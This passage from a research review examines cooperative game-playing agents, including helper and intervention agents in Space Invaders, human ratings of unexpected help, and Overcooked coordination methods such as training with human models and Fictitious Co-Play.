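Two missing scores would show how good S4 really is. The published table has no result for S4 with a copy of itself and none for S4 with the other half of its original pair. Researchers can also measure the effect of training together by repeating the whole training several times and then exchanging partners between runs. If D is the average score of two halves from the same run, and O the average score of two halves from different runs, then

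(D − O) / D

is the share of the score that depends on having trained together. A large value for S4's network would mean that the expert comparison mainly measures broken habits.

An expert without such habits would be a better control, and the chess experiments of Hamade and colleagues come closer to having one. Leela had never trained with a teammate, yet its team lost to the team of the weaker but more compatible expector. The chess results therefore support the claim that skill alone does not make a good partner. The Atari experiments support the narrower claim that long training with one partner can make an agent a bad partner for another.

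### What equal training leaves open

The bounded helper, bH(S2), is a stronger control than the expert because extra training can't explain its results. It trained for the same number of episodes as S2, and together they scored as much as two S3 agents, each of which had trained for longer than either of them.

But agents trained for the same number of episodes may not get equal practice. An episode lasts until the game ends, so an agent that keeps the game going sees more screens and makes more decisions in each one. If games with the bounded helper lasted longer than those in which S2 learned, the helper had more practice. Training both for the same number of screens would remove this difference.

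The bounded helper also had an easier task than S2. S2's network learned to control two ships at once, both of which played badly at first, while the helper learned to control one ship beside a partner that already had some skill and never changed. The helper may therefore have become better at aiming and dodging than S2 in the same number of episodes, regardless of what it learned about S2's habits. One could test this by training another agent under the same conditions with a very different frozen partner, then pairing it with S2. The off-target helpers were trained this way, and they too beat self-pairing, so at least part of what a helper learns is useful with more than one partner.

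Some of the 115 percent gain may only restore what S2 lost when the researchers separated it from its original companion. The baseline for that gain is self-pairing, which Tylkin and colleagues describe as playing with "another copy of itself". Each frozen agent is the policy for a single ship, so if both ships then run the same policy, S2 plays without its original companion. In the two-sides game, an expert that always goes left would earn 10 points with its usual companion but only 4 with a copy of itself. Two copies of S2 may likewise score less than the two halves of the network from which S2 came. A score for the original pair at each stage of training would show how much of the gain only makes up for this loss.

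### Chance and repeated training

The published scores are averages, with no measure of how much scores varied between games or training runs. Variation between games could hardly account for the helpers' gains. For S2's gain of 1,300 points to be within two standard errors of zero, individual scores would need a standard deviation of about 4,600 points, several times the averages.

The expert's effect on S2 is much less certain. The difference is 171 points, which would be within two standard errors if the standard deviation were about 600 or more. Scores may well vary that much, since three quick hits can end a game early. The losses with S2-close and S2-distant are larger and harder to attribute to chance.

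Variation between training runs could matter more, because two agents trained in the same way from different random starting points can play quite differently. Averaging 100 games of one trained agent doesn't reduce this uncertainty. It is less of a concern for the helper results, since five fully trained helpers and one bounded helper all produced large gains, and all six training runs are unlikely to have been lucky. But the expert's five results all come from the same agent, S4, and if it developed unusually rigid habits, it would do badly with every partner.

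### Who scored the points

The most serious gap in the evidence is that Tylkin and colleagues report only joint scores. A pair's total depends on how fast each player scores and how long the game lasts:

joint score = (helper's points per second + partner's points per second) × length of the game in seconds

The published scores are compatible both with a helper that protects its partner and with one that mostly works alone. Suppose H(S2) scored at the same rate as S2 and left S2's own scoring rate unchanged, but made the games last twice as long. The total would rise from 1,134 to 2,268, and that increase is 87 percent of the observed gain. If instead the games lasted no longer and S2 still scored its usual 567 points, the helper would have earned the other 1,867 itself, more than three times as much as its partner.

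ACKTR could certainly learn to play well alone, since it averaged about five times as many points in the single-player game as the highest joint score in the two-player experiments. The rules and training differed, but a helper with a fraction of that ability could have earned 2,434 points without any contribution from S2.

The pairs' total scores rise with the partner's skill, from 1,701 for S1 and its helper to 3,844 for S3 and its helper. This shows that the partner mattered, but not that it scored many of the points itself, since a better partner also loses fewer of the shared lives and so gives the helper more time to score.

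Later research on human-machine teams makes it plausible that the trained helpers' results came from acting alone. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, found that high scores typically came from the machine acting independently. They used a version of Overcooked in which both players move at the same time, so that the machine's speed would not largely determine the score. In one kitchen, each cook could make simple soups alone, but the pair could earn more per soup by passing ingredients across a counter and mixing them.

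The researchers wrote two simple sets of rules by hand, one for cooks who worked separately and one for cooks who shared ingredients. The first pair earned 306 points and the second earned 408. A neural network trained with a varied population of partners averaged only 295, about the same as working separately, even with the artificial teammate it had trained with. People who played with such agents didn't score much higher than the pair that worked separately either.

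Paleja and colleagues suspect that the training partners were responsible. About a third of them acted completely at random, so the learning agent had to make up for teammates who contributed nothing. In Space Invaders, a helper trained with a weak frozen partner faces the same pressure. The pressure should be strongest for H(S1), because its partner, S1, comes from the earliest stage of training and often couldn't be relied on to cover part of the screen.

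However, the Overcooked agent had to cope with many partners, while each Atari helper trained with just one. If S2 reliably covers some part of the screen, H(S2) sees that behaviour in every training game and can learn to depend on it. An agent trained for a mixed population has less reason to risk depending on one partner's behaviour. The Overcooked results therefore show that a trained agent can score well without much cooperation, but not that the Atari helpers did so.

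More recent work confirms that agents can miss an unfamiliar partner's offers to cooperate. Biswas and colleagues paired four kinds of trained agent with a scripted cook who kept placing onions on a counter for the agent to use. In a kitchen where cooperation was optional, one kind of agent averaged 0.60 useful exchanges, compared with 4.4 if it had followed the matching strategy. Two other kinds took up none of the offers and earned no points.

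The method of counting exchanges does not carry over directly to Space Invaders, because the two ships never hand anything over and each can fire regardless of what the other has done. Help is also harder to see in this game. A helper might shoot the aliens that are about to bomb its partner, or stay away from the aliens its partner can easily reach.

Other researchers have tried to reward this kind of help directly. *Using reinforcement learning to design an AI assistant for a satisfying co-op experience* (2021) describes an assistant for a Space Invaders game whose reward depends on which aliens it shoots. While the player has more than three lives, the assistant earns 50 points multiplied by the horizontal distance between the player's ship and the alien. When the player has fewer than three lives, it earns 50 points multiplied by one minus that distance. An alien at a distance of 0.8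 is therefore worth 40 points in the first case and 10 in the second. This gives the assistant a reason to clear the far side of the screen at first and defend the player later.

The same project scored an agent playing alone and a pair whose second ship acted at random. The Atari study lacks these two baselines, which would show how much of each total score depended on a competent partner.

A new study could get most of the missing information without extra training by recording the length of each game, which ship lost each life, and each player's rewards before they are added together. The multiplayer extension of the Arcade Learning Environment by Terry, Black and Santos already returns a separate reward for each player.

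## Overriding a partner, and what people count as help

A helper that controls only its own ship can't stop its partner from flying into a bomb, though it can shoot the alien first or make room. In some experiments, researchers have therefore let one player replace the other's actions.

### Intervention games

Dimitrakakis and colleagues defined such games in 2017 as a special case of the multi-view decision process, in which two players share a reward but may disagree about how the world works. At each step of a c-intervention game, player 1 chooses an ordinary action. Player 2 chooses either an ordinary action or a null action, a₀, which does nothing. If player 2 chooses a₀, player 1's action takes effect. Any other choice replaces player 1's action and costs both players c:

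reward = ρ(s) if player 2 chooses a₀, and ρ(s) − c(s) if player 2 overrides

Here ρ(s) is the usual reward in state s, and the cost, which may differ from state to state, represents the effort of taking over. Without it, a person might always prefer to steer manually and ignore the program. Any single-player decision problem can become an intervention game this way.

In the 2017 simulations, player 1 was the AI and player 2 was a simulated human, who responded to the AI's policy according to its own, mistaken model. The player with the worse understanding of the world therefore made the final decision.

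The first simulation was a drive along a multilane highway. Faster lanes carried a higher risk of an accident, but the human overestimated that risk and wanted to drive in a slower lane than was best. In the second, the players had to find food on a five-by-five grid while maintaining a shelter that could collapse if neglected. Food appeared at random in one of the top five squares. The human overestimated the probabilities in this world, and also the chance that a diagonal move would go wrong. Both simulations ran for 100 steps.

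Dimitrakakis and colleagues compared an informed AI, which allowed for the human's mistaken model, with a naive one, which did not. As a reference, they calculated the result when both players followed the human's model, which is equivalent to giving the human full control with no penalty for taking over. They varied the size of the human's error with the penalty fixed, then the penalty with the error fixed.

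The informed AI did considerably better than both alternatives. But when overriding carried little penalty, the naive AI did worse than the human's faulty plan, even though its model of the world was correct.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a stretch of highway is actually worth 10 points in the fast lane, 9 in the middle lane and 7 in the slow lane. The human agrees about the slow lane but thinks the middle lane is worth 6.5 and the fast lane 3. An override deducts 1 point. The naive AI steers into the fast lane. The human expects 7 − 1 = 6 points from taking over and 3 from staying, so the human moves the car to the slow lane and the pair earns 6. They would have earned 7 if the AI had driven in the slow lane itself. An informed AI picks the middle lane. The human still prefers the slow lane, but expects 6 points from overriding and 6.5 from staying, so the human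 doesn't override and the pair earns 9.

| Who plans the route | Points if an override costs 1 | Points if an override costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human, with full control | 7 | 7 |
| Naive AI, which the human can override | 6 | 10 |
| Informed AI, which the human can override | 9 | 10 |

When the penalty for overriding is 5, the human accepts the fast lane, because they now expect only 2 points from taking over. In the simulations too, the results with an AI came closer to those of the best joint plan as the penalty rose, while the results of the human's own plan did not.

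The simulations don't show that overriding should always carry a high penalty, because the AI's model was correct in every one of them. Anything that discouraged the human from interfering was therefore bound to help. If the AI had been wrong about the lanes and the human right, the same penalty would have discouraged the human from correcting the AI's mistakes.

### When the helper can override

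For their Atari experiments, Tylkin and colleagues reversed the roles. Their Intervention-AI plays its own side of the game and can also replace its partner's actions, with a penalty for each replacement. They trained Intervention-AIs for particular artificial partners in Space Invaders and Fall Down and tested them in the same way as the Helper-AIs. The Intervention-AI did better than the Helper-AI in both games despite the penalty, by an especially large margin in Fall Down.

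The direction of this result is expected, because an Intervention-AI can choose never to override its partner, so a perfectly trained one can't do worse than a perfectly trained Helper-AI. The size of the gain is more informative, since it depends on how many of the partner's mistakes are worth correcting. In Fall Down, a few well-timed overrides could keep a lingering partner from dying at the top of the screen, which may be why overriding helped so much there.

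The ability to override makes the joint score an even weaker sign of teamwork. If the penalty for overriding is very low, an Intervention-AI could replace every action of its partner and play both sides alone. The score would probably be excellent even though the partner contributed nothing. Knowing what share of the partner's actions the Intervention-AI replaced would make the gain easier to interpret.

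### When overriding pays

Overriding is only useful if the helper is right about what the partner should have done. Suppose a correct override gains 50 points, for instance by moving the partner's ship away from a bomb, and a mistaken one loses 40, because the partner had a good reason for its move. Let q be the chance that the helper has misjudged the situation. The expected result of an override is then

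50(1 − q) − 40q − c = 50 − 90q − c

At c = 10, this is positive when q is below 40/90, or about 44 percent. With no penalty for overriding (c = 0), the limit would be about 56 percent. At c = 50, even a helper that never misjudged anything would gain nothing.

The value of q depends on the partner as well as the helper. For example, a helper might override every move it judges to be a mistake, catching 90 percent of real mistakes but normally also overriding 10 percent of good moves. If 30 percent of a clumsy partner's moves are mistakes, the helper correctly overrides 27 percent of all moves and wrongly overrides 7 percent, so q is 7/34, or about 21 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other partners, at c = 10.

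| Partner | Moves that are mistakes or do harm | Good moves that look wrong to the helper | Chance of misjudgement, q | Average result per override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 30% | 10% | 21% | +21 |
| Skilled, with a familiar style | 5% | 10% | 68% | −21 |
| Skilled, with an unusual style | 5% | 40% | 89% | −40 |
| Hostile | 80% | 10% | 3% | +38 |

Overriding a clumsy partner helps by a comfortable margin. The same helper does harm with a skilled partner whose style is familiar, even though it is no worse at recognising mistakes, because real mistakes are so rare that most of the moves it flags are not mistakes. The problem is worse if the skilled partner has an unusual style, because many good moves also look wrong to the helper. With either kind of skilled partner, the helper should override only when it is much more certain than usual, or not at all.

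The Atari result may not extend to unfamiliar partners. Tylkin and colleagues tested each Intervention-AI with the artificial partner it had been trained to help, so it should rarely have mistaken that partner's habits for errors. An Intervention-AI trained with a beginner could learn that overriding usually helps, and then do a lot of damage when paired with a skilled person who plays differently.

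Overriding a hostile partner can gain nothing, even though the helper is almost always right, because saving one life may take several overrides. The calculation counts each override separately, and a hostile partner won't stop after one. If the helper moves a clumsy player's ship out of danger, the player will usually keep it out, whereas a hostile player can steer straight back. If it takes five overrides to save a life worth 50 points, the penalty of 10 points per override uses up the whole gain.

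The helper could make a hostile partner harmless by overriding all of its actions. At about fifteen actions a second, the partner takes 1,800 actions in a two-minute game, so a penalty of just 1 point per override would total 1,800 points. That is more than the 1,701 points that the novice S1 and its helper averaged in Space Invaders. Whether overriding protects a helper from sabotage therefore depends mostly on the size of the penalty.

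### Unexpected help in Space Invaders

The losses from mistaken overrides described so far are all in game points. A person may also mind being overridden even when the override is correct, or may not see a higher score as help. Two studies using a different version of Space Invaders looked at how people judge an agent that helps them.

In *Studying Human-Agent Interactions in Space Invaders*, Large and colleagues (2020) had participants play with a cooperative agent, which helped destroy the participant's enemies, and an uncooperative one, which destroyed only its own. Although participants had no reason to expect cooperation, they rated the cooperative agent as more helpful and were more inclined to help it in return.

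The follow-up, *Perceptions of the Helpfulness of Unexpected Agent Assistance* (Candon, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), compared two ways of helping. In its game, each player had four lives and a separate score. The participant earned points for every enemy destroyed on the left half of the screen, whoever shot it, and the agent earned points for those on the right. When the agent crossed to the left and destroyed enemies there, only the participant gained points. The instructions did not mention that the players could help each other.

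Each participant played two games, in varying order. In one, the agent helped early. It crossed to the participant's side after destroying a quarter of its own enemies and stayed until half of the participant's were gone. It returned once the participant's side was 70 percent clear and destroyed the rest. In the other game, the agent helped late, crossing over only after it had cleared its own side. The agent matched its firing rate to the participant's so that fast and slow players would get similar help. Candon and colleagues told some participants that their partner was a person, others that it was a computer, and others that it was AI.

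They recruited 360 people online and analysed 186 of them. They excluded most of the others because a slow internet connection kept the agent from destroying any of their enemies in at least one game. The ratings below are averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Early help | Late help |
|---|---|---|
| "The co-player was helpful" | 4.23 | 4.64 |
| "The co-player was annoying" | 3.61 | 2.77 |
| "I liked the behavior of the co-player" | 4.12 | 4.78 |
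| Competence | 4.48 | 5.13 |
| Agent's enemies that the participant destroyed | 3.13 | 0.13 |

People rated the late helper somewhat more helpful, although it came over only once, near the end. The difference came mainly from participants who played with the early helper first. They rated the early helper 3.99 and the late helper 5.00, while those who played in the opposite order rated the two about equally. Telling participants the agent was a person made it seem warmer but not significantly more helpful.

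Participants' ratings of how helpful the agent was had almost no correlation with how many of their enemies it destroyed (−0.06) or with their final score (0.02), and neither correlation differed significantly from zero. The ratings correlated much more strongly with liking the agent's behaviour (0.63) and with finding it annoying (−0.47).

Despite these numbers, people may still have been right about what helped them. An enemy that reached the bottom ended the game for both players, so an agent that stayed on its own side until that side was clear may have protected the participant better than one that left early. Candon and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that finishing one's own work first seems more logical. Participants may have wanted a long game, an easy one or a high score, and the researchers gave them no incentive to prefer any of these. The study shows that a count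 of useful shots is a poor substitute for asking people what helped them, even in a game where each of those shots adds to their own score.

### Returning the favour

With the early helper, 129 of the 186 participants destroyed at least one of the agent's enemies, and all 129 did so only after the agent had come over to help them. With the late helper, only ten participants destroyed any of the agent's enemies, and eight of them had met the early helper in their first game. However, the late helper had no enemies left by the time it came over, so participants could not return its help in the same game.

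The participants' explanations make the early result look less like gratitude. Of the 129 participants, 83 said they had helped the agent, 35 said they had not, and 11 were unsure. Of the 83 who said they had helped, 25 gave the most common reason, that they had finished with their own side. Twelve mentioned returning a favour, and nine said they felt like a team. Some of those who said they had not helped thought they were competing with the agent.

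When an agent clears part of a person's side, that person has less to do there, so some people would probably have crossed over even if they didn't want to reciprocate. Large and colleagues' comparison with an uncooperative agent doesn't fully rule this out, because that agent left participants with more enemies of their own. Either way, people changed where they played in response to the help, which a frozen partner cannot do.

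### A good score with a teammate nobody wanted

In the Yale game, the players had separate scores, so the ratings can't be compared directly with a joint score. Hanabi, a cooperative card game, is a closer match because the players succeed or fail together. They build stacks of cards in order, and each player sees everyone's cards except their own and relies on a limited number of hints from the others.

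In a 2021 MIT Lincoln Laboratory study, 29 people played Hanabi with two artificial teammates, without knowing which was which. One was a learned agent that had set a record for play between artificial agents that had never met before. The other followed rules written by programmers. Scores did not differ statistically between the two teammates, but all 29 participants preferred the rule-based one.

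Participants described the learned agent as unpredictable and untrustworthy, and disliked it even when the team scored well. One participant thought that the rule-based agent was dumb but workable, and that the learned agent knew the rules but didn't play like part of a team. Moves that seemed illogical damaged trust the most, especially if they had no obvious benefit. Participants who considered themselves experts, as most did, were more likely to give up on the learned agent.

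The experiment had only 29 people, so it could have missed a modest difference in score, but a unanimous preference is hard to attribute to chance. Hanabi players have to work out why a teammate gave a hint, so a teammate they can't understand is a practical problem as well as an irritating one. Space Invaders depends less on reading the other player's intentions, so people might tolerate a strange helper more there.

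### What people prefer in a partner

Later experiments have measured score and preference in a fast-moving game that is more like Space Invaders. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had people and agents catch moving targets in a circular arena, aiming for the highest possible team score. The researchers wrote five agents by hand. The Ignorant agent planned as if it were alone. The other four used the same planning method but also took the person into account, such as by not chasing a target the person was already pursuing, keeping to a different area, or going for targets the person was unlikely to want. Participants played a round with each of two agents and then chose the one they preferred.

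People much preferred an agent that considered them, with little or no loss in team score. When at most five targets were on the screen, teams with the Ignorant agent had the highest average score, but people chose that agent in only 20 percent of its pairings. The Omit agent, one of the considerate agents, came a close second on team score, and people chose it 65 percent of the time. With up to fifteen targets, the Omit agent's team score was at least as high as the Ignorant agent's, and people chose it 62 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the Ignorant agent.

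People preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own, and they disliked an agent that outscored them more than one that scored lower. Neither the person's score nor the agent's had a noteworthy effect on the choice on its own. When targets were scarce, people also disliked agents that took targets people were already chasing. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people want to contribute meaningfully to the team.

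In the Atari games, a Helper-AI that shot nearly every alien itself would resemble the Ignorant agent, raising the total score but reducing the person's share of it. A researcher who wanted the person to contribute more could subtract a penalty for unequal scores from the training reward, though this might also teach the helper to stop shooting when its partner falls behind.

Another option is to give the person more control. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) used a training method called behaviour shaping, which lets people adjust how their artificial partner behaves in a shared workspace. In one experiment, they hid the controls and found that the method still produced effective partners compared with agents trained by self-play. Unlike an Intervention-AI, this approach lets the person decide what the helper does.

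### When to step in

A helper that can override its partner needs a penalty that reflects more than game points. Suppose the clumsy partner from the earlier example dislikes each override as much as losing 20 points. The full penalty then rises from 10 to 30, and overriding is worthwhile only if the chance of misjudgement is below 20/90, or about 22 percent. For this partner it was 21 percent, so an override that seemed to gain 21 points is now worth less than 2. A helper trained only on the score would keep overriding at the same rate.

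Researchers working on AI copilots, which support a person without taking over the task, face a similar problem with advice. One group at the Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH) assumes that users will tolerate only limited interruption. It is trying to characterise "critical states", the situations in which a copilot needs to step in, so that the copilot can stay out of the way the rest of the time. In 2026 the group also presented work on situations where a copilot should adapt its advice to the user's limitations, preferences or misunderstandings. This resembles the highway example, where the middle lane was the best choice only because the human would not accept the fast one.

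Language models seem to have trouble judging when to hold back. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which a model acts as teacher to a simulated student working on a problem, such as debugging a program. The model follows the student's reasoning and decides whether, when and how to intervene. The models help too much. Stepping in too early deprives a student of the chance to work out the answer, even if the advice is correct. Because the benchmark's students are simulated, it can't measure how real students feel about being interrupted.

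## Helping partners the agent was not trained with

Each Atari helper learned with one frozen partner. The people who later play with it will behave differently from that partner, and so will most other programs. The helper's usefulness therefore depends on how much it still helps a new partner.

### Unfamiliar partners and hostile partners

A helper is robust to unfamiliar partners if it still raises the joint score with players it never met in training, provided that they are trying to play the game. The natural measure is an average. If P(p) is the chance of meeting partner p, the helper should score well on

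sum over all partners p of P(p) × J(h, p)

Robustness to a hostile partner depends instead on the lowest value of J(h, p) over everything a partner could do, however unlikely, because a hostile partner tries to bring it about. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, explain why this is too strict a test of ordinary cooperation. In Overcooked, a partner that can do anything can stand at the delivery counter and block every soup, so every agent scores zero and the test can't tell a good helper from a bad one.

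A helper can lose many points with an unfamiliar partner, even a well-meaning one, because wrong expectations about the other player do more harm in cooperative games than in competitive ones. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent expects a perfect opponent and chooses the option that guarantees at least 3 points. If the opponent makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent expects a perfect partner and aims for the 8 points they could earn together. If the partner makes a mistake, they get 1, the worst result in the game.

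### Off-target scores in Space Invaders

Tylkin and colleagues tested each of their five fully trained helpers with all five artificial partners, which gives 20 off-target pairings. Raw scores are hard to compare across partners, since some partners are easier to help than others. A fairer measure is the share of the possible gain that a helper keeps. If H(p) is the helper trained for partner p, then

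retained gain = (J(h, p) − J(p, p)) / (J(H(p), p) − J(p, p))

For example, two copies of S1 earn 878 points, S1 with its own helper earns 1,701, and S1 with H(S2) earns 1,587. S1's own helper therefore adds 823 points and H(S2) adds 709, or 86 percent of that gain. The table gives the joint scores, with the retained gain in brackets when a helper plays with a partner it was not trained with.

| | S1 | S2 | S2-close | S2-distant | S3 |
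|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-pairing | 878 | 1,134 | 1,111 | 1,141 | 2,141 |
| H(S1) | 1,701 | 2,294 (89%) | 1,185 (9%) | 1,449 (25%) | 3,538 (82%) |
| H(S2) | 1,587 (86%) | 2,434 | 1,227 (14%) | 1,548 (33%) | 3,792 (97%) |
| H(S2-close) | 1,254 (46%) | 1,836 (54%) | 1,932 | 1,405 (21%) | 2,733 (35%) |
| H(S2-distant) | 1,414 (65%) | 2,197 (82%) | 1,210 (12%) | 2,375 | 3,838 (over 99%) |
| H(S3) | 1,282 (49%) | 2,204 (82%) | 1,220 (13%) | 1,670 (43%) | 3,844 |

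Every helper beat self-pairing with every partner, but the gains varied widely. H(S1) raised S2's score by 102 percent but S2-close's by only 7 percent, or 74 points. This was the smallest gain, and it would be within two standard errors of zero if individual scores had a standard deviation of about 260 or more. The other off-target gains with S2-close were nearly as small. All four were measured against the same self-pairing average, so they could all have appeared because that average was low by chance. Still, these helpers scored far higher with S2-close than the expert did.

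### Style matters more than skill, with some exceptions

H(S2) lost little when its partner was better or worse than S2. It kept 97 percent of the possible gain with S3, which scores almost twice as much as S2 in self-pairing, and 86 percent with the novice S1. But it kept only 33 percent with S2-distant and 14 percent with S2-close, even though both are about as skilled as S2. This suggests that differences in skill were not the main problem. H(S1) shows the same pattern.

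The rest of the table complicates this conclusion. H(S2-distant) kept 82 percent of the gain with S2 and nearly all of it with S3, although S3 differs from S2-distant in both style and skill. So a helper trained with an unusual partner may do well with ordinary ones, while helpers trained with ordinary partners fail with unusual ones. This may be because S2-close and S2-distant react to where the other ship is. Their own helpers could learn to steer them by moving, but the other helpers had no reason to learn this. However, H(S2-close) kept only 54 percent of the gain with S2, so training with an unusual partner doesn't always help with ordinary ones. Skill also matters in some pairings, since H(S3) kept only 49 percent with S1.

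Five partners are too few to settle the question. S1, S2 and S3 come from the same network, so they may share habits that make it easy for a helper to move between them. The two partners with unusual styles learned from different rewards. To separate these effects, a researcher could train another agent to S2's level with the ordinary reward but from a new random start. If H(S2) also did badly with that agent, the cause would be the separate training rather than a preference for distance.

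There is also no common scale for how much two partners differ, so S2-close might differ more from S2 than S1 does. Only two partners have an unusual style. Both have a medium level of skill, and both styles concern distance from the other ship. A partner that fires at unusual moments or always attacks the top row might be easy to help. The figures come from one game, one learning algorithm and one trained copy of each helper.

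### The test with ten people

Tylkin and colleagues also tested four agents with ten human participants, though none of the agents had trained with a person. In ordinary play, the average joint scores were 704 with S2, 545 with the expert S4, 1,547 with H(S2) and 1,083 with the bounded helper. H(S2) more than doubled the score that people achieved with S2, and the bounded helper raised it by 54 percent. These figures exclude the games in which people sometimes had to act unexpectedly.

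The participants scored somewhat lower than the novice agent, S1, with each partner, but their results were similar. S1 earned 1,587 with H(S2), 1,337 with the bounded helper and 694 with S4. The participants played through a browser, which may explain part of the difference.

The most important missing number is the score of two people playing together, the nearest human equivalent of self-pairing. Without it, we can't calculate how much H(S2) helped people in the sense used so far. If two participants would have averaged 800 points together, H(S2) nearly doubled their score, but if they would have averaged 1,600, it was slightly worse than another person. The test shows only that people scored more with H(S2) than with S2 or S4.

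The sample is also small. If each average comes from ten people with one score each, the 843-point advantage of H(S2) over S2 would be within two standard errors of zero only if scores had a standard deviation of at least about 940 points. That seems unlikely when the average with S2 was 704. The 159-point difference between S2 and S4 would be within two standard errors of zero if the standard deviation were only about 180, so the evidence that the expert is a worse partner for people is weak. The order of the games could also matter, because participants would already have had practice if they played with H(S2) last.

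### Training with a model of human play

An obvious way to prepare an agent for a human partner is to train it with a model that plays like a person. Carroll and colleagues did this in a simplified version of Overcooked, in which each soup takes three onions and earns 20 points. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the action a person took in each game situation, to build two models from these recordings. The agent trained with a model built from one half, and a second model built from the other half stood in for a new person in tests.

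They froze the first model and trained an agent to best-respond to it. This agent is in effect a Helper-AI whose partner imitates people. Agents trained by self-play did far worse with the stand-in than with copies of themselves, and struggled to match a network that only imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better with the stand-in.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. In some kitchens it outscored pairs of people, a comparison the Atari study lacks.

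The advantage was smaller with people than with the stand-in, probably because people adapt. For example, self-play agents kept carrying soup along one route even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to move aside. The human model never adapts, so an agent trained with it can't learn to benefit from a partner who does.

The method is also limited by the quality of the model, and in the two hardest kitchens the cloned players were poor. Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. A cloned player behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so the agent may just have practised in a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely, but accepted that sufficiently varied training might recover most of the lost performance without any human data.

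### Training with a population of partners

Strouse and colleagues tested that possibility with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random start, and saved each one before training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end, which produced 96 frozen partners. They then trained a new agent to earn the highest average score across all of them. The partners differ in habits, such as which way to step when two cooks meet, because they come from separate runs, and in skill because they were saved at different stages of training. The researchers describe the method as an extension of the Atari work, which had used one partner from one run.

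A varied population can teach an agent to recognise its partner, as the two-sides game shows. Suppose half the partners go left 80 percent of the time and the other half go right 80 percent of the time. A helper that always takes the right earns 8.8 with the first group and 5.2 with the second, for an average of 7.0, and always taking the left gives the same average. But a helper with memory can watch one round and then always take the side its partner left open. It identifies the partner's preference correctly 80 percent of the time, so in later rounds it averages

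0.8 × 8.8 + 0.2 × 5.2 = 8.08

If the agent watches three rounds and goes by the majority, the average rises to about 8.4. Training with one frozen partner never rewards watching, because the agent has nothing to find out. Strouse and colleagues gave their agents a network with memory.

When the population included partially trained partners, the agent and a human stand-in delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when it contained only fully trained partners. When the agent played with untrained partners, the average was 8.6 with the mixed population and 1.0 with the fully trained one. In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play had the highest average score across the kitchens, and participants preferred it to every alternative, including an agent trained with a human model. That model was trained on only five recorded games per kitchen, though, less than a third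 as many as Carroll and colleagues had used.

The large benefit from varying skill may be compatible with the Atari results, because the Overcooked agents that did badly had practised only with experts, while every Atari helper had trained with a partner that still made mistakes. A helper may need some experience of clumsy play, but beyond that the exact amount may matter less.

Saved copies from many runs are also limited because they all pursue the same reward, and adding more copies would not change that. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. Onion soup takes fewer moves, so partners trained for the highest score cook only that. A person who dislikes onions may want to make tomato soup, and a Fictitious Co-Play agent then spoils that plan.

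### One helper, several helpers or a population

Training for one partner requires the fewest resources, and no other method should do better with that partner. But not knowing who the partner will be lowers the expected score. If the five artificial partners in the Atari games were equally likely, the best single helper would be H(S2-distant), with an average joint score of 2,207. Choosing the best helper for each partner would raise the average to 2,457. Almost three fifths of this improvement would come from S2-close, which earns 1,210 points with H(S2-distant) and 1,932 with its own helper.

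A system could therefore keep several specialised helpers and work out during the game which one to use. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) develops this idea for Overcooked. Its agent learns a best response to each of a range of strategies, then estimates its partner's type and adjusts during the game. It outperformed existing methods overall with artificial partners and also worked well with people. The paper describes the agent as adapting to new partners "in a similar strategy space", so it could still adapt poorly to a partner with a completely new style.

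Training a best response to a population requires no separate step for choosing a helper, but it takes longer, and the agent may give up points with one partner to gain more with others. A human model requires recordings of people playing, but it is the only one of these methods based on how people play.

### What an average score can hide

An agent that does well on average may still fail badly in some situations. Knott and colleagues looked for such failures with unit tests, which programmers use to check how software handles specific cases. Each test puts the agent in a situation where the right behaviour is obvious. If the partner insists on delivering the soup it is holding, the agent should get out of the way. If the partner stands still, as a person might after stepping away from the keyboard, the agent should take over its tasks. Other tests leave a finished soup on a counter or start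 with the agent holding the wrong object.

No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65 percent. Higher scores were possible, since a planning program the researchers wrote by hand passed 86 percent of the tests about unusual situations and 95 percent of those about unusual partners. It also passed 75 percent of the tests that called for remembering what the partner had done, although it had almost no memory.

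Test results and average reward did not always improve together. When the researchers started training games from situations in recordings of human play, the agents passed more tests in nearly every category, but their average reward with new partners stayed the same or fell. A developer who looked only at reward would have rejected the change. Mixing cloned players with hand-designed human models in the training population raised the average reward but had little effect on test results, probably because the partners used to measure average reward were also such a mixture.

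More variety among training partners didn't always help. A population of cloned players was better than a single one, but a population of hand-designed models was no better than one such model, and often worse. Knott and colleagues suspect that the hand-designed models differed so much that the agents had trouble learning to play with all of them.

The off-target scores in Space Invaders are averages over 100 games, so they might not show failures of this kind. Tylkin and colleagues' software can move the ships, so similar tests would be easy to set up. For example, a researcher could place both ships side by side under the last column of aliens and check whether the helper makes room. Passing any set of tests would not prove that a helper is robust, because the designer may have missed a situation that matters.

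### The methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use Fictitious Co-Play mainly as a baseline, and newer methods beat it. *OvercookedV2* (2025) makes the test harder by limiting how far each player can see, giving the players different information and varying their starting positions. These changes were made because the original game had significant shortcomings as a test of coordination.

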